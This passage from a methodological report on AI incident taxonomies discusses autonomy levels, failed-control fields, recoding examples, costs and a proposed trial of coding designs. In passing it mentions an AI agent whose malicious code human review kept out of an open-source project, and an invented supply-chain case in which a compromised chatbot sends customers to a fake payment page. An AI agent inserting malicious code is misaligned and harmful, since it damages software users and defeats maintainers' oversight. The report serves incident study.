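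Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook for their study of corporate disclosures already has a related field, which records who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. They sort the answers using the OECD's four levels of action autonomy. The examples in the table apply their definitions to cases from earlier sections.

| Level | How the system's act led to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
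| Human out of the loop | It took effect without anyone reviewing it or being able to stop it | Air Canada's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy |
| Human on the loop | The system acted by itself while a person monitored it and could intervene | A test car drives itself with an attentive operator on board |
| Human in the loop | A person approved or carried out each decision, draft or alert | A lawyer files a chatbot's draft with invented precedents |
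| Human support | The act was a person's, with the system as a tool | A scammer clones a relative's voice |

Coders can also write "unknown". Under the codebook, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so it doesn't matter that Air Canada's customer could have checked the policy himself. If a company automatically suspends every account that a system scores above some threshold, no human is in the loop, because nobody reviews the individual cases. For the resources that data centres consume, coders record the level of whatever act led to the harm, or "unknown", so they don't have to treat a model as having decided to use electricity.

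The levels describe how a system was used, not how much it contributed to the harm. An incident with no human in the loop may still be mainly the fault of a company that chose not to have anyone check the system's work.

The Tempe crash doesn't quite fit any level. The operator could have intervened, so she was not "out of the loop". But "on the loop" requires a person who monitored the system, and she was watching a television show. A coder has to decide whether the field describes the arrangement Uber planned or what happened that night. It would be clearer to record the planned arrangement and add another field for the control that failed.

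That field would follow STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure of control. Coders would list each check or barrier that should have prevented the harm and record whether it was missing, switched off, ignored or too weak. For Tempe, the entries would include the operator's monitoring, which she neglected, and Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off. Coders could also record controls that worked, such as the human review that kept an AI agent's malicious code out of an open-source project in July 2026.

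A coder with hindsight can always imagine another safeguard, so the rules could limit the field to controls that the organisation already had, that a law or standard required, or that official investigators said were missing.

### Recoding one warning

A longer form would add detail to the MIT Repository's warning about the complex toolchain of language models (the software and code libraries used to build them). The repository labels the entity "other". The warning doesn't specify an intent or a time, so those fields should also be "other" under the rules that Slattery and colleagues used.

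The table recodes the warning using separate questions and the marks "known" and "potential". Its last column codes an invented incident in which the warning comes true. An attacker hides malicious code in a library, and a company skips its usual check and uses the library to build a chatbot. The chatbot then sends customers a link to a fake payment page, and they lose money.

| Question | The warning | The invented incident |
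|---|---|---|
| Which component was involved? | Known: the toolchain | Known: the library |
| Whose act came last? | Unknown | Known: customers paid after the chatbot sent the link |
| Who could have stopped it? | Potential: the model's developer | Known: the company, by checking the library |
| Which change would have prevented it? | Potential: checking the tools | Potential: carrying out the usual check, if it would have found the code |
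| Who set the goal? | Unknown | Known: the attacker |
| What was the level of action autonomy? | Unknown | Known: human out of the loop |
| Which control failed? | Unknown | Known: the company's check, which it skipped |
| Who is legally answerable? | Unknown | Unknown until a court or regulator decides |

For the warning, the form adds one known fact and two reasonable guesses. It separates the weak component from whoever might exploit it, and it records that the author did not say who that would be. This is more informative than "other", but five of the eight entries are still unknown, and a coder could have recorded most of the added information by splitting "other".

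The form adds much more for the incident. Under the present scheme, a coder would probably choose "human" and "intentional" because of the attacker. Those labels would be accurate but would leave out the chatbot that delivered the link and the check the company skipped. The company can make sure nobody skips the check again, even though it can't do much about the attacker's intentions.

A taxonomy should not treat the answer to any single question, such as who acted last, as the cause. The customers acted last, but only because the chatbot had deceived them.

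### What a longer form costs

If a longer form added 20 minutes per incident, one coder would need more than 500 extra hours for the AI Incident Tracker's 1,600 incidents, and coding them twice would double that. Language models are faster. Allmendinger and colleagues had one model code all 9,001 of their incidents, including the autonomy level, and a second model code a tenth of them. They required a quotation from the source for every label so that others can check it. But they report no separate agreement figure for the autonomy level, so it isn't clear how consistently coders can apply it.

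People may also leave long forms unfinished. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the full database.

More time doesn't help if the evidence is missing. Allmendinger and colleagues could not identify any provider or deployer of the AI system for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents (45%) in the category of malicious actors and misuse. A form that also covered failed controls would probably have even more gaps, because journalists seldom learn what a company's safeguards were. If analysts then dropped the incomplete records, they would be left mostly with incidents that officials had investigated or journalists had covered closely, and the causes of those incidents may not be typical.

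Changing the categories can also make old and new figures impossible to compare. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dilemma: a taxonomy based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but continual revision breaks comparisons over time. Health statisticians faced this problem when WHO revised its classification of diseases. They coded the same deaths under the old and new versions and calculated a comparability ratio:

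ratio = deaths assigned to a cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

AI researchers could do the same with a sample of incidents. If they assigned 70 of them to "AI" under the old rules and 56 under the new ones, the ratio would be 0.8, and they could multiply earlier counts by 0.8 to estimate the counts under the new rules. They would need separate ratios for different kinds of incident, because a rule change that hardly affects deepfakes might reclassify many car crashes.

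Finally, the more fields a record has, the less likely coders are to agree on all of them. If they agree on each field 90% of the time, and disagreements in different fields are unrelated, they will agree on all three fields of the present scheme for 73% of incidents (0.9³). With eight fields, that falls to 43% (0.9⁸). Researchers should therefore report agreement for each field. A disagreement about who could have stopped the harm is easier to investigate than one about "the main cause", because it is clearer what evidence would settle it.

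Given these costs, using the longest form for everything makes little sense. The Repository could split the "other" category for its risk descriptions and leave the rest of the scheme unchanged. Incident databases could keep the present label for continuity and add other contributors, each with a confidence mark and a quotation. They could reserve the full set of questions for incidents that caused serious harm or led to an official investigation.

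### A trial of the designs

Researchers could test these recommendations by having coders classify the same incidents under five designs: the current single label, several labels, relevance scores, a single label assigned by a fixed rule, and separate questions with confidence marks. The procedure could build on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot.

The trial would need many more incidents than the pilot's 10. With 120, an observed agreement of 70% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Researchers would assign coders to incidents and designs at random. No coder would see the same incident twice, because answering the detailed questions first could influence their choice of a single label. Using two coders for each combination of incident and design would produce 1,200 records and take 400 hours, at an average of 20 minutes per record.

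For each design, researchers would measure coding time, the share of "unknown" entries and agreement on each field, corrected for chance. They would also need to measure accuracy, because coders can agree on a wrong answer. To allow this, about 30 of the incidents could be ones that officials later investigated. Coders would see only the early news reports, and researchers would count how many of the investigators' contributing factors appeared in each record and how many entries conflicted with the investigators' findings. Another group could code the same incidents from the investigators' reports. If the second group agreed much more often, missing evidence would explain much of the first group's disagreement.

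The trial should also test whether the records help anyone prevent harm. Researchers could give safety engineers only the coded record of an incident, ask them to propose changes, and compare their proposals with the official recommendations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB addressed none of its recommendations to operators, but an engineer who saw only the label "human" might propose better operator training.

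The researchers should decide in advance what would count in favour of each design. If several labels with quotations led to nearly as many of the official recommendations as the full set of questions, in half the time, the shorter form would be the better choice for most incidents. If a fixed rule produced the highest agreement but omitted most of the contributing factors, databases could use it to follow trends but not to decide what to repair.
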